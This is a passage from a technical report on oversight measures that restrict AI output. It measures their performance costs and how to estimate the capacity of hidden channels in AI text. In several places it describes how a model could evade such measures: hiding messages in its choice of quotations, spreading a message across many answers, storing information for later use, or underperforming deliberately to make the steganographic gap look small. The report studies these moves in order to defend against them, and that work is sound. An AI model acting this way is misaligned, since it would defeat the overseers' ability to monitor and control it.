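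The largest interaction, −12.2 points, combines five scores and counts the baseline twice, so it does not measure the effect of JSON alone. If each score has the same independent error, its standard error is double that of an ordinary drop from baseline. It is also the most extreme of 40 interactions, so it is likely an overestimate. It is best to test a restriction with the rest of the prompt that a system will use, because a format that looks harmless alone may lower scores when combined with other instructions.

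Code in JSON can also be scored as wrong when it is right. JSON stores line breaks as escape codes, and models sometimes escape them twice. Jadhav and colleagues found that almost every affected program fails its tests unless the double escaping is corrected.

Code-editing formats produce much larger differences. To save time, developers often ask a model for a diff (a list of changes) instead of the whole revised program. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to use different output formats and tested them on five sets of editing problems.

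| What the model had to write | Average pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole program | 57.1 |
| Each changed function in full | 57.3 |
| Each changed block, such as a loop, in full | 56.0 |
| Changed lines with at least three neighbouring lines, located by their text | 54.4 |
| Changed lines with the fewest neighbours needed, located by their text | 45.7 |
| Changed lines with three neighbouring lines, located by line number | 33.2 |
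| Changed lines alone, located by line number | 14.1 |

The most compact format lowered the score by 43 points, although the model had trained on it. Printing line numbers beside the original code raised the score only to 31.1 per cent. The model often got the line numbers wrong, which put otherwise correct edits in the wrong place. Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining losses partly to fragments that cut across the structure of the code, which would explain why rewriting complete functions worked as well as rewriting the whole program.

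A format can also fail when the edit is correct. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) converted 97 correct edits into two common formats and applied them, with no model writing the edits. Diffs with line numbers reproduced every result. Search-and-replace instructions failed on 11 edits because the text to replace appeared more than once in the document. Line-number diffs are therefore more reliable if the writer makes no mistakes, but they are very hard for a small model to write correctly.

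Stronger models may lose less performance. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 performed about equally well with whole files and with search and replace. Neither format depends on line numbers, which caused the worst results for the Qwen model.

Accuracy on structured documents also depends on the notation. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) compared JSON with TOON, a more compact notation for the same data. Averaged over all models, first-attempt accuracy fell with TOON from 94.8 to 90.5 per cent for lists of users, and from 90.0 per cent to zero for invoices. Adding constrained decoding to JSON changed the average for each of the four document types by at most 3.3 points, but Hermes 4 405B's accuracy fell from 92.5 to 35.0 per cent. Neither notation is a freeform baseline, so the comparison between them shows the effect of choosing one format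 over another. Models have also been trained on far more JSON than TOON.

Paraphrasing conflicts with the task itself when the text is a quotation, contract or poem. Rewording a quotation makes it false, even though the paraphraser has followed its instructions. Changing "shall" to "may" can remove an obligation from a contract, and a faithful paraphrase of a poem can lose the rhyme and metre. Few studies have measured these losses. An evaluator could check quotations by exact match and have lawyers compare the duties in both versions of a clause. Poems would need human readers who don't know which version is the original. Exempting such passages from paraphrasing would avoid the losses, but a model could then hide a message in its choice of quotation.

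### Long documents and long tasks

The editing experiment by Laban and colleagues does not test a restriction, but it does show which documents models have trouble reproducing. These are the average scores for GPT-5.2 after one edit and its reversal:

| Type of document | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Science and engineering | 97.3 |
| Code and configuration | 95.6 |
| Creative and media | 94.4 |
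| Structured records | 91.5 |
| Everyday documents | 89.9 |

Python was the only one of the 52 domains in which most models still scored at least 98 after ten edits and reversals. Repetitive documents generally scored higher than natural prose, but repetitiveness and natural prose each shifted scores by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Structured records such as accounting ledgers scored lower than creative work, despite their regular layout.

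Scores fell further on longer documents. After ten edits and reversals, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. A paraphraser tested on short answers may therefore look safer than it would be on long reports.

Most of the loss came from a few large failures, with single rounds that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounting for about 80 per cent of it. For GPT-5.4, 13.9 per cent of runs had such a failure in the first round. If every round carried the same risk, about 78 per cent of runs (1 − 0.861¹⁰) would have had one after ten rounds, but only 55.2 per cent did. The risk probably varies a great deal between documents, so an average failure rate doesn't reliably predict the risk for any one document.

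For an agent, a small cost at each step could become a large one by the end. Suppose an agent completes each step correctly 99 per cent of the time in free form and 98 per cent of the time under a restriction. If a task has 20 steps and any error ruins it:

success in free form = 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82 per cent

success under the restriction = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67 per cent

The one-point drop in success at each step has become a 15-point drop over the whole task. The gap grows to about 25 points at 70 steps, then shrinks to about 12 at 200, because by then the agent fails most tasks even without the restriction. A benchmark of extremely long tasks could therefore make a restriction look less harmful than it is.

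Giving GPT-5.4 tools for reading files, writing files and running code did not help in Laban and colleagues' experiment. It scored 68.3 with the tools and 71.5 without them. The set-up was basic, though, and real agents can sometimes notice and correct an error, which would reduce the loss.

There is little direct evidence on restricted agents. Neither Pai's paraphrasing experiment nor Anthropic's test of word limits in Claude Code shows how the performance loss changes with the number of steps. To find out, an evaluator would need tasks of several lengths and a record of where each attempt first went wrong.

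### Four explanations

A restriction may lower performance because the model reasons inside the restricted text. If so, tasks that need long working should lose most, and letting the model reason in a separate trace should help. The mathematics results fit this explanation well. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, allowing a trace significantly improved accuracy under a template in 22 of 24 mathematics comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. Fan classified 81 answers that were right in free form but wrong under the long template. The model had left out reasoning or answered too early in 36 of them, and 22 contained arithmetic errors.

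Haiku also tended to lose more on tasks where its free-form answers were longer. On problems that it and Sonnet both solved in free form, its median answer had 665 tokens for hard mathematics, 527 for logical deduction, 430 for object tracking and 392 for knowledge questions. Its losses followed the same order, from 34 points in hard mathematics to a small gain on knowledge questions. But truncation caused most of the loss in mathematics, and the other differences are small. Logic puzzles fit this pattern less well, since a trace helped in 13 of 24 comparisons and hurt in 8.

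A stricter output format can even improve performance when it lets the model leave the calculation to a computer. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) had 15 models answer questions about JSON data, either directly or by writing Python code. Ten did better with direct answers when they only had to extract a value, but all 15 did better with code when they had to filter or combine values.

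Another explanation is that tasks lose most when the wording itself matters. The clearest evidence comes from editing formats, where a wrong line number spoils an otherwise correct change. Writing quality supports this explanation less clearly, because LaTeX can accommodate any good sentence. Two-stage generation also recovered much of the loss, so the loss seems to come from writing prose and markup at the same time. A proper test would require paraphrasing text whose style or exact words matter.

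Headroom fits the mathematics results, as discussed earlier, and it fits Lee and colleagues' science results better after the chance correction, since models with lower scores lost a larger share of their ability. Object tracking is the main exception. GPT-4o mini scored 90 per cent on it in free form and lost 24 points, but lost only 8 points on logical deduction, from a starting score of 79 per cent. Castillo's test with worked examples found a similar loss on object tracking, so the result is probably not a fluke. The model has to update every position after each swap, and skipping one update can make the answer wrong, so where the reasoning happens predicts this loss better than the baseline score does.

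That weakness also resembles accumulating error, since each position depends on the one before. The document experiments show that damage can build up over many edits, but they do not compare restricted with unrestricted output. Accumulation is a good reason to test long tasks, but so far there is little evidence of how much it adds to the performance loss a restriction causes.

### The evidence by task

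In this table, strong evidence means consistent results across several models and hundreds of questions. Weak evidence comes from one small experiment or a single reported figure. Blank cells mark combinations for which this report has no usable measurement.

| Task | Restriction | Measured loss | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Short template | 6.1 points on average for five open models; little or none for newer closed models | Strong |
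| Hardest competition mathematics | Long JSON template | 28 points for GPT-4o mini; 4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 with enough tokens | Moderate |
| University-level mathematics questions | Shorter reasoning | 2 points when GPT-4o ignored grammar; 39 when it gave only the answer | Moderate; 2024 model |
| Mathematics | Live paraphrasing of the reasoning | | |
| Logic puzzles | Short template | From an 11-point average loss to a 10-point average gain, depending on the model | Strong that the effect varies |
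| Object tracking | Long JSON template | 24 points for GPT-4o mini; about 1 point or less for three other models | Moderate |
| Graduate science | Short template | 4.3 points on average, or 18% of above-chance performance | Moderate |
| Open-ended writing | LaTeX | 4.8 to 15.7 points on a judge's scale | Moderate |
| Open-ended writing | Paraphrasing | | |
| Writing code | JSON or XML, with a role and urgent language | 3 to 12 points beyond the separate effects, for GPT-4o models only | Weak |
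| Editing code | Diff in place of the whole program | From none to 43 points, depending on the diff | Strong for small trained models |
| Questions about detailed documents | Paraphrasing of the agent's input | 9 points | Weak |
| Summaries of spam emails | Paraphrasing of the model's input | None found | Moderate |
| Coding by an agent | Limits on visible text | 3% in one evaluation | Weak |
| Quotations, contracts and poems | Paraphrasing | | |
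| Agent tasks of increasing length | Any | | |

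## Drawing and reading a capacity-utility curve

A capacity-utility curve shows how much performance an overseer gives up for a smaller channel. Each point is one setting of a restriction, with residual capacity in bits on the horizontal axis and task performance on the vertical axis. Capacity is harder to measure than performance. Capacity figures come from two very different methods, and confusing them can make a restriction look much safer than it is.

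### Counting the permitted outputs

If a model must answer with one of 64 fixed templates and software rejects everything else, a receiver can see only 64 different outputs, so one answer can carry at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. This upper limit on capacity comes from counting the possible outputs, so it holds for any sender and receiver, including ones the overseer has never thought of.

The count has to include everything the receiver can observe. If the model can answer either immediately or after a noticeable pause, each template becomes two signals and the ceiling rises to 7 bits. A free field for a ten-letter name could add as many as 47 bits.

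The 6-bit ceiling also includes the information in the answer itself. If four of the 64 templates are equally good answers to each question, a model that always answers well has only 2 bits left for other information, and it can use the remaining 4 only by giving worse answers. An overseer might notice the worse answers, but 6 bits is the safer figure because nothing prevents a model from giving a few of them.

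Counting is much less useful for free text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the ceiling for a 100-token answer is 100 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 1,661 bits, but nearly all the token sequences this counts are gibberish. Counting only the wordings a reader would accept gives a much lower figure. Because that figure depends on judgements about what is acceptable, it is an estimate, not a guaranteed ceiling.

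### Testing what a receiver recovers

The alternative is to try sending something. The evaluator draws random messages, a cooperating sender hides them in its outputs, and the restriction is applied. A receiver who knows the code then tries to recover the messages. The usual score is mutual information, which measures how much the receiver's reading R reveals about the message M:

I(M; R) = Σ p(m, r) × log₂ [p(m, r) / (p(m) × p(r))]

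The sum covers every pair of message and reading. p(m, r) is how often the two occur together, and p(m) × p(r) is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. If the readings are unrelated to the messages, every logarithm is zero, and so is the total.

Suppose each message is a single random bit, and the receiver reads it correctly 90 per cent of the time, whether it is 0 or 1. Each of the two correct pairs occurs 45 per cent of the time and each of the two wrong pairs 5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if they were unrelated:

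I = 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits

The result is well below 0.9 because the receiver can't tell which readings are wrong. It falls to 0.19 bits at 75 per cent accuracy and to zero at 50 per cent. It is back to 0.53 at 10 per cent, since the receiver can reverse every reading.

Errors reduce a channel's capacity without eliminating it. With enough repetition and error correction, a sender could in principle transmit close to 530 reliable bits using 1,000 of these noisy ones.

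Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of inputs could produce. A test covers only the codes someone tried, so its result is a lower bound on capacity. For example, *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) reports about 39 bits per kilobyte in text from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and about 14 after paraphrasing. The paraphraser removed nearly two-thirds of what that code carried, but another code might have lost less, so the residual capacity could be well above 14 bits per kilobyte.

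### Why small tests find information that isn't there

A small test can overestimate mutual information, which makes the estimate unreliable even as a lower bound. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains that noise in limited data can look like information, and that these errors do not average out to zero because mutual information cannot be negative.

Suppose an evaluator sends two 0s and two 1s to a receiver who guesses each one by tossing a coin. Of the 16 equally likely sets of guesses, one matches the messages and one reverses them, and each of these gives an estimate of 1 bit of mutual information. Eight others give 0.31 bits and six give zero. The average estimate is 0.28 bits, although the true mutual information is zero.

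Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, describe how this bias shrinks with more samples and grows with the number of categories. When the receiver learns nothing, a standard approximation is:

bias ≈ (messages − 1) × (readings − 1) / (2N × ln 2) bits

With a one-bit message and N = 100 trials, the bias is only about 0.007 bits. With 64 possible messages and 64 possible readings, it is still 0.29 bits after 10,000 trials.

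To correct the estimate for bias, the evaluator can shuffle the data by pairing each message with a reading from a randomly chosen trial, recalculate the mutual information, repeat this many times, and subtract the average from the original estimate. The subtraction may remove slightly too much, because shuffling destroys any real information and Lorenz and colleagues found that the bias is larger when there is less real information. When the estimate serves as a floor, subtracting too much is safer than subtracting too little.

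The capacity estimate also needs a confidence interval. If the receiver reads 90 of 100 random bits correctly, the 95 per cent interval for accuracy runs from about 82 to 95 per cent. If errors are equally common for 0s and 1s, that range corresponds to a capacity of 0.33 to 0.72 bits per message.

Capacity is harder to measure when messages are large. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on how large a lower bound on mutual information can be if it must hold with high confidence and assume nothing about how the data are distributed. Such a bound, computed from N samples, will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 34 bits for 10,000 samples (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Guaranteeing 100 bits this way would take roughly 90 trillion samples. The limit does not apply if the evaluator draws the messages at random from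 a known list, which is a good reason to design the test that way.

### An invented curve

Suppose an evaluator tests free text and four restrictions on the same 500 questions. The evaluator finds the capacities of the 64-template and yes-or-no restrictions by counting, and estimates the other three capacities from the number of acceptable wordings.

| Setting | Capacity per answer (bits) | Accuracy (%) | Cost (points) |
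|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 300 | 80 | – |
| Loose schema | 120 | 74 | 6 |
| 100-token limit | 100 | 78 | 2 |
| 64 templates | 6 | 60 | 20 |
| Yes or no | 1 | 45 | 35 |

A setting is on the frontier if it is more accurate than every setting with a lower capacity, so we can find the frontier by working upwards from the lowest capacity. Yes or no, the 64 templates and the 100-token limit are all on the frontier, and so is free text, because it is the most accurate. The loose schema is dominated, because the 100-token limit has both a lower capacity and a higher accuracy. On these figures, an overseer who cares only about capacity and accuracy has no reason to choose the schema.

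The accuracy gained per bit of capacity falls sharply along the frontier as capacity increases. Moving from yes-or-no answers to 64 templates adds 15 points of accuracy and 5 bits of capacity, or 3 points per bit. Moving from the templates to the 100-token limit adds 18 points and 94 bits, or about 0.2 points per bit. Removing the limit adds only 2 more points and another 200 bits. Plotting capacity on a logarithmic scale keeps the two smallest settings from overlapping at the edge of the graph.

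A line drawn between two points shows the averages the overseer could get by mixing the two settings, but it is not a measurement of the settings in between. If the overseer applies the 64 templates to a random half of the questions and the 100-token limit to the rest, average accuracy is 69 per cent and average capacity is 53 bits. Half of the answers can still carry 100 bits each.

Filters need more care than random mixing, because a model may influence which answers the filter selects. An answer that passes unchanged keeps its full capacity. In Dimgba and Williams (2026), *StegoGuard-LM*, filter settings that blocked more hidden messages also rewrote more harmless answers (about 1, 34 or 100 per cent of them).

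#### Error bars

The frontier is less certain than it looks in the table. Suppose the loose schema and the 100-token limit give different results on 20 per cent of the questions. The paired interval for the 4-point difference then runs from about 0.1 to 7.9 points, which is just enough to conclude that the limit is more accurate. With 100 questions, the interval would run from −4.7 to 12.7 points.

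The 100-token limit would also dominate free text if free text's true advantage were zero or less. Its measured advantage is 2 points, but if 12 per cent of its results differ from those under the limit, the interval runs from −1 to 5 points, so a true advantage of zero or less is possible.

Capacity needs horizontal error bars. The two counted values are exact if the count missed nothing. If each of the other estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the 100-token limit has a capacity between 50 and 200 bits and the schema between 60 and 240. The schema might then have a lower capacity than the limit, so it would no longer be clearly dominated. Using the same method for both helps, because an error that affects them equally doesn't change their order.

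Lower bounds on capacity are not enough to rank two settings. Suppose receivers recover 40 bits from answers under the limit and 70 from answers in the schema. A better code might recover 150 bits from the first and still only 70 from the second. One setting is certain to have the lower capacity only if its upper bound is below the other's lower bound.

#### Many small messages

Six bits sounds negligible, but a receiver who sees many answers can combine them:

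10,000 answers × 6 bits = 60,000 bits

That is 7,500 bytes, enough for about 1,250 words of plain English. An overseer who wants no more than 600 bits to leave the system could allow only 100 template answers. These figures are upper limits. A sender would have to keep track of its place in the message across separate answers, but a per-answer limit does not prevent that.

A fair comparison of output restrictions uses capacity per completed task or per day. If a user needs 20 yes-or-no answers to learn what they could have learned from one template, the yes-or-no restriction allows 20 bits and the templates allow 6, even though the yes-or-no restriction seems tighter when measured per answer.

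### A frontier from a word game

*SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) reports an empirical frontier for the related problem of informing an ally without informing an adversary. The model sees a category, a list of 10 to 12 words and a secret word from the list, and writes a short message about the secret. The ally, who knows the secret, must pick this message out from five decoys. The adversary, who doesn't know the secret, tries to guess it from the message.

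Three language models played both roles, and the researchers averaged the probabilities the models gave to the correct choices. Utility is the ally's success and leakage is the adversary's, both scaled so that chance scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100. The table shows some of the results over 1,394 games.

| Source of the message | Leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym for the category | 7.6 | 31.5 |
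| Random word | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Human participants | 33.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.9 | 63.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.2 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| Synonym for the secret | 71.0 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.4 | 98.5 |

Among these rows, the category synonym, the humans, Gemma and DeepSeek form the frontier. Gemma is on the frontier only because its utility is one point higher than the humans', and it leaks far more than they do. A one-point difference means very little here, because scores typically varied by about five points between the three judging models.

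Averages can also hide what happens in individual messages. Avsian and Heck calculated utility × (1 − leakage) for each message. Applying that formula to GPT-5.4's average utility and average leakage gives about 32, but scoring message by message gave 21, because its useful messages tended to be the ones that leaked. A system that gave away the secret in half its messages and wrote nonsense in the other half would appear in the middle of the graph, even though none of its individual messages would fall there.

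Most of the points come from different models, so an overseer could move between them only by changing models. Gemma's results under different prompts are closer to a capacity-utility curve. Asking it to reason first lowered leakage from 59.2 to 47.9 and utility from 92.2 to 83.4. Asking it to write a message and then base a second message on the first lowered leakage to 26.4 and utility to 63.3.

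Leakage in this game differs from channel capacity, which assumes that the receiver shares a code with the writer. The adversary has no such code, so a message with zero leakage could still identify the secret to someone who had agreed on one with the writer. A choice among 12 words can carry up to 3.6 bits this way. The game also measures only information about the secret, though a message could carry unrelated information.

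### Curves from private text rewriting

Private text rewriting has a longer record of plotting usefulness against protection. The aim is to reword a person's text so that readers cannot learn who wrote it or recover private details. Many methods use differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee whose strength depends on a number called the privacy budget, written ε. In its basic form, for any two original texts x and y and any rewritten text z:

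Pr(z | x) ≤ e^ε × Pr(z | y)

When the budget is near zero, the rewriter is almost equally likely to produce z from either original, so z gives very little information about which one it came from. A larger budget lets the output depend more on the input.

This guarantee limits channel capacity to at most ε nats, or about 1.44 × ε bits, because it holds for every input, including one that a sender designed to carry a message. Useful values of the budget ε are often so large that this limit has little practical value. Some methods state the budget per token. At 2 per token, a 100-token rewrite has a total budget of 200 and a limit of about 289 bits, almost as much as free text in the invented example.

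Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025), in *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting*, measured the effect of rewriting on three classification tasks. In one of their methods, DP-Prompt, a model paraphrases the text and the temperature sets the privacy budget. They ran it with FLAN-T5 Large, a small model from 2022, at temperatures of 1.5 and 1.0, which correspond to budgets of 1.33 and 2 per token. For each setting they trained a new classifier on the rewritten text.

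| Task | Accuracy on originals (%) | Budget 1.33 per token (%) | Budget 2 per token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news article | 98.5 | 29.3 | 88.2 |
| Field of a research abstract | 46.6 | 29.5 | 34.8 |
| Whether one text follows from another | 86.9 | 54.3 | 60.1 |

Loosening the budget recovered 85 per cent of the lost accuracy on classifying news topics, but only 18 per cent on judging whether one text follows from another. A few remaining words can be enough to show that an article is about sport, while the logical relation between two texts may depend on a single "not". Two budgets are too few to show the shape of a curve, because the news score might rise steadily between them or jump at some point.

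*I Am No One* (2026) shows how widely methods can differ. On one dataset, a classifier's score for identifying authors was 66 on the original texts, 53 after ordinary paraphrasing and 26 after paraphrasing guided by a profile of the author's style. A differentially private method with a privacy budget of 25 lowered the score to 7 but made the text nearly unreadable. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, rose to about 8,770, compared with 41 for the originals and 42 for the guided paraphrases.

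Other studies measure usefulness by similarity to the original. In one experiment, *DP-Fusion* (2025) plots this similarity against an attacker's success in picking the private details from five candidates. As the limit was loosened, the paraphrases gradually became more similar to the original and less private. But similarity is a poor substitute for task performance, as discussed earlier, and it partly measures the same thing as leakage, because a text closer to the original usually reveals more about it.

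#### The same budget, different leakage

Plotting two rewriters against ε does not put them on the same scale. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods by giving an attacker a rewritten text and two candidate originals, then converting the attacker's success rate into a measured privacy loss. For the two methods that define ε per sentence, the measured loss stayed near zero even at nominal values of 1,000 or more. The three that define it per token leaked much more at the same nominal values. The sixth, which applies ε to short statements extracted from the text, fell in between.

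The measured losses also matched the usefulness of the text better than the nominal budgets did. Classifiers trained on output from the two methods with almost no measured loss performed poorly, despite the methods' very large budgets. When the budget for one of these methods, DP-BART, rose from 1,000 to 2,500, its output became both less useful and harder to attribute. Li and colleagues found that it had started to produce generic text from its training data. Loosening a restriction can therefore move a point down and to the left.

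With 10,000 trials, the highest privacy loss their test can report is about 7.54, even if the attacker is right every time. A correct choice between two candidates conveys at most 1 bit, so the test cannot distinguish a rewrite that reveals a few facts from one that reveals the whole text. The test is good for ranking rewriters, but its privacy-loss results cannot be plotted on an axis of bits per answer.

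### Measuring hidden information by the advantage it gives

The number of bits doesn't measure how much harm the information could do. One bit that signals whether a program should attack matters more than a thousand bits of trivia. Anwar and colleagues therefore propose the steganographic gap, which measures hidden information by how much it helps a model that can read it.

They compare a receiver, which may know the code, with a sentinel, a trusted model that does not. Each attempts a task with and without the suspicious text:

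benefit = score with the text − score without it

steganographic gap = receiver's benefit − sentinel's benefit

Suppose both models score 50 per cent without the text. With it, the receiver scores 95 per cent and the sentinel 60. Their benefits are 45 and 10 points, so the gap is 35 points. Dividing this gap by the receiver's benefit gives a normalised gap of 0.78, so the sentinel cannot use 78 per cent of the help the receiver gets.

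In the coin-tracking experiment described earlier, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had never learned any of the code, and 0.29 when it had learned part of it. Giving the sentinel more time to reason about the text also reduced the gap. The measure therefore depends on the sentinel as well as the text. A weak sentinel can create a gap where nothing is hidden, because it fails to follow ordinary reasoning. It can also produce a negative gap if it needs help from the text more than the receiver does. Testing several sentinels of different ability helps separate these cases.

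The choice of task matters just as much. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in reasoning traces but left the numbers readable. The gap was close to zero when the task was to work out the answer, but large when the task was to detect remarks about being tested. An auditor who checks only the answers would miss the hidden remarks, so the researchers suggest using a set of tasks based on specific threats.

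A paraphraser can close the gap either by stopping the receiver from using the information or by letting the sentinel use it too. The trained paraphraser described earlier nearly eliminated the gap by helping the sentinel. A comparison paraphraser, trained to preserve the answers but not to reduce the gap, left much of it in place.

The steganographic gap cannot replace capacity on the horizontal axis, because the trained paraphraser's output could still carry the message to an outside receiver. This is a problem for an overseer who wants to stop secrets from leaving the system. But for one who wants to read a model's reasoning, a graph of performance against the gap is useful, as long as the axis label gives the unit as points and names the task and the sentinel.

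The gap also doesn't measure information whose effects appear only after the test ends. For example, a receiver that stores a password for next month gains nothing on today's task. The model could also underperform deliberately to make its benefit look smaller. Counting the permitted outputs avoids both problems because the resulting upper limit on information doesn't depend on how the message is used.

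### Misreading the curve

The most dangerous mistake is to read a lower bound on capacity as an upper bound. Meisenbacher and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify which of ten people wrote a review after DP-BART had rewritten it with a privacy budget of 1,000. A classifier trained on the original reviews scored 17, and one trained on rewritten reviews scored 61. The text was equally revealing in both tests, so the higher score came from a better attacker. Someone who ran only the first test might have concluded that little information survived. On a graph, an arrow pointing right from each tested value can show that the true capacity may be higher.

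Length is another poor substitute for capacity. A model that must send one of two standard 500-word notices can transmit only 1 bit, while a model free to choose any ten-digit number can transmit 33. The length-accuracy curves discussed earlier have tokens on the horizontal axis, and it would be wrong to relabel that axis in bits because predictable words carry very little information and a name or number can carry a lot.

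A curve for one task may be badly wrong for another. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, removed one personal detail at a time from 384 prompts and had a reward model score Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. Removing details about people's relationships lowered the score by 14.25 when the user wanted a specific task done, but by only 2.07 in personal conversations. Removing health details lowered it by 5.78 in personal conversations and raised it by 0.12 in analysis. The 384 prompts are spread over up to 42 combinations of purpose and detail, so the small gains may be noise, but the largest differences probably are not. A team that measures only analysis tasks could conclude that removing health details does not lower answer scores. Drawing a separate curve for each important task is better than averaging across tasks.

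A curve for one paraphraser does not describe paraphrasing in general. In *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, Arnold (2026) used two methods to rewrite 9,691 web documents at five privacy budgets from 10 to 250, and measured how far the style moved from the originals. As the budget grew, the method that replaces words within the sentence came steadily closer to the original style. The method that generates a new paraphrase stopped improving and never got close. At the tightest budgets, neither curve moved consistently in one direction.

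Arnold attributes the plateau to the paraphraser's training data, which taught it a narrow style. Li and colleagues tested the same method and found that its measured privacy loss was also flat across budgets, because it kept producing sentences in the style of its training examples. Both methods are built on models from 2019, so the heights of these curves don't predict how a current paraphraser would perform. Their shapes are still a useful warning that a flat section may come from the rewriter's tendencies, and that a different rewriter might do better at the same budget.

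One method can have more than one curve. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025) found that distributing the same total budget across a text according to how sensitive each part was gave better privacy and a better trade-off than distributing it evenly. An overseer who changes the paraphraser, its prompt or the way it allocates its changes should measure the points again.
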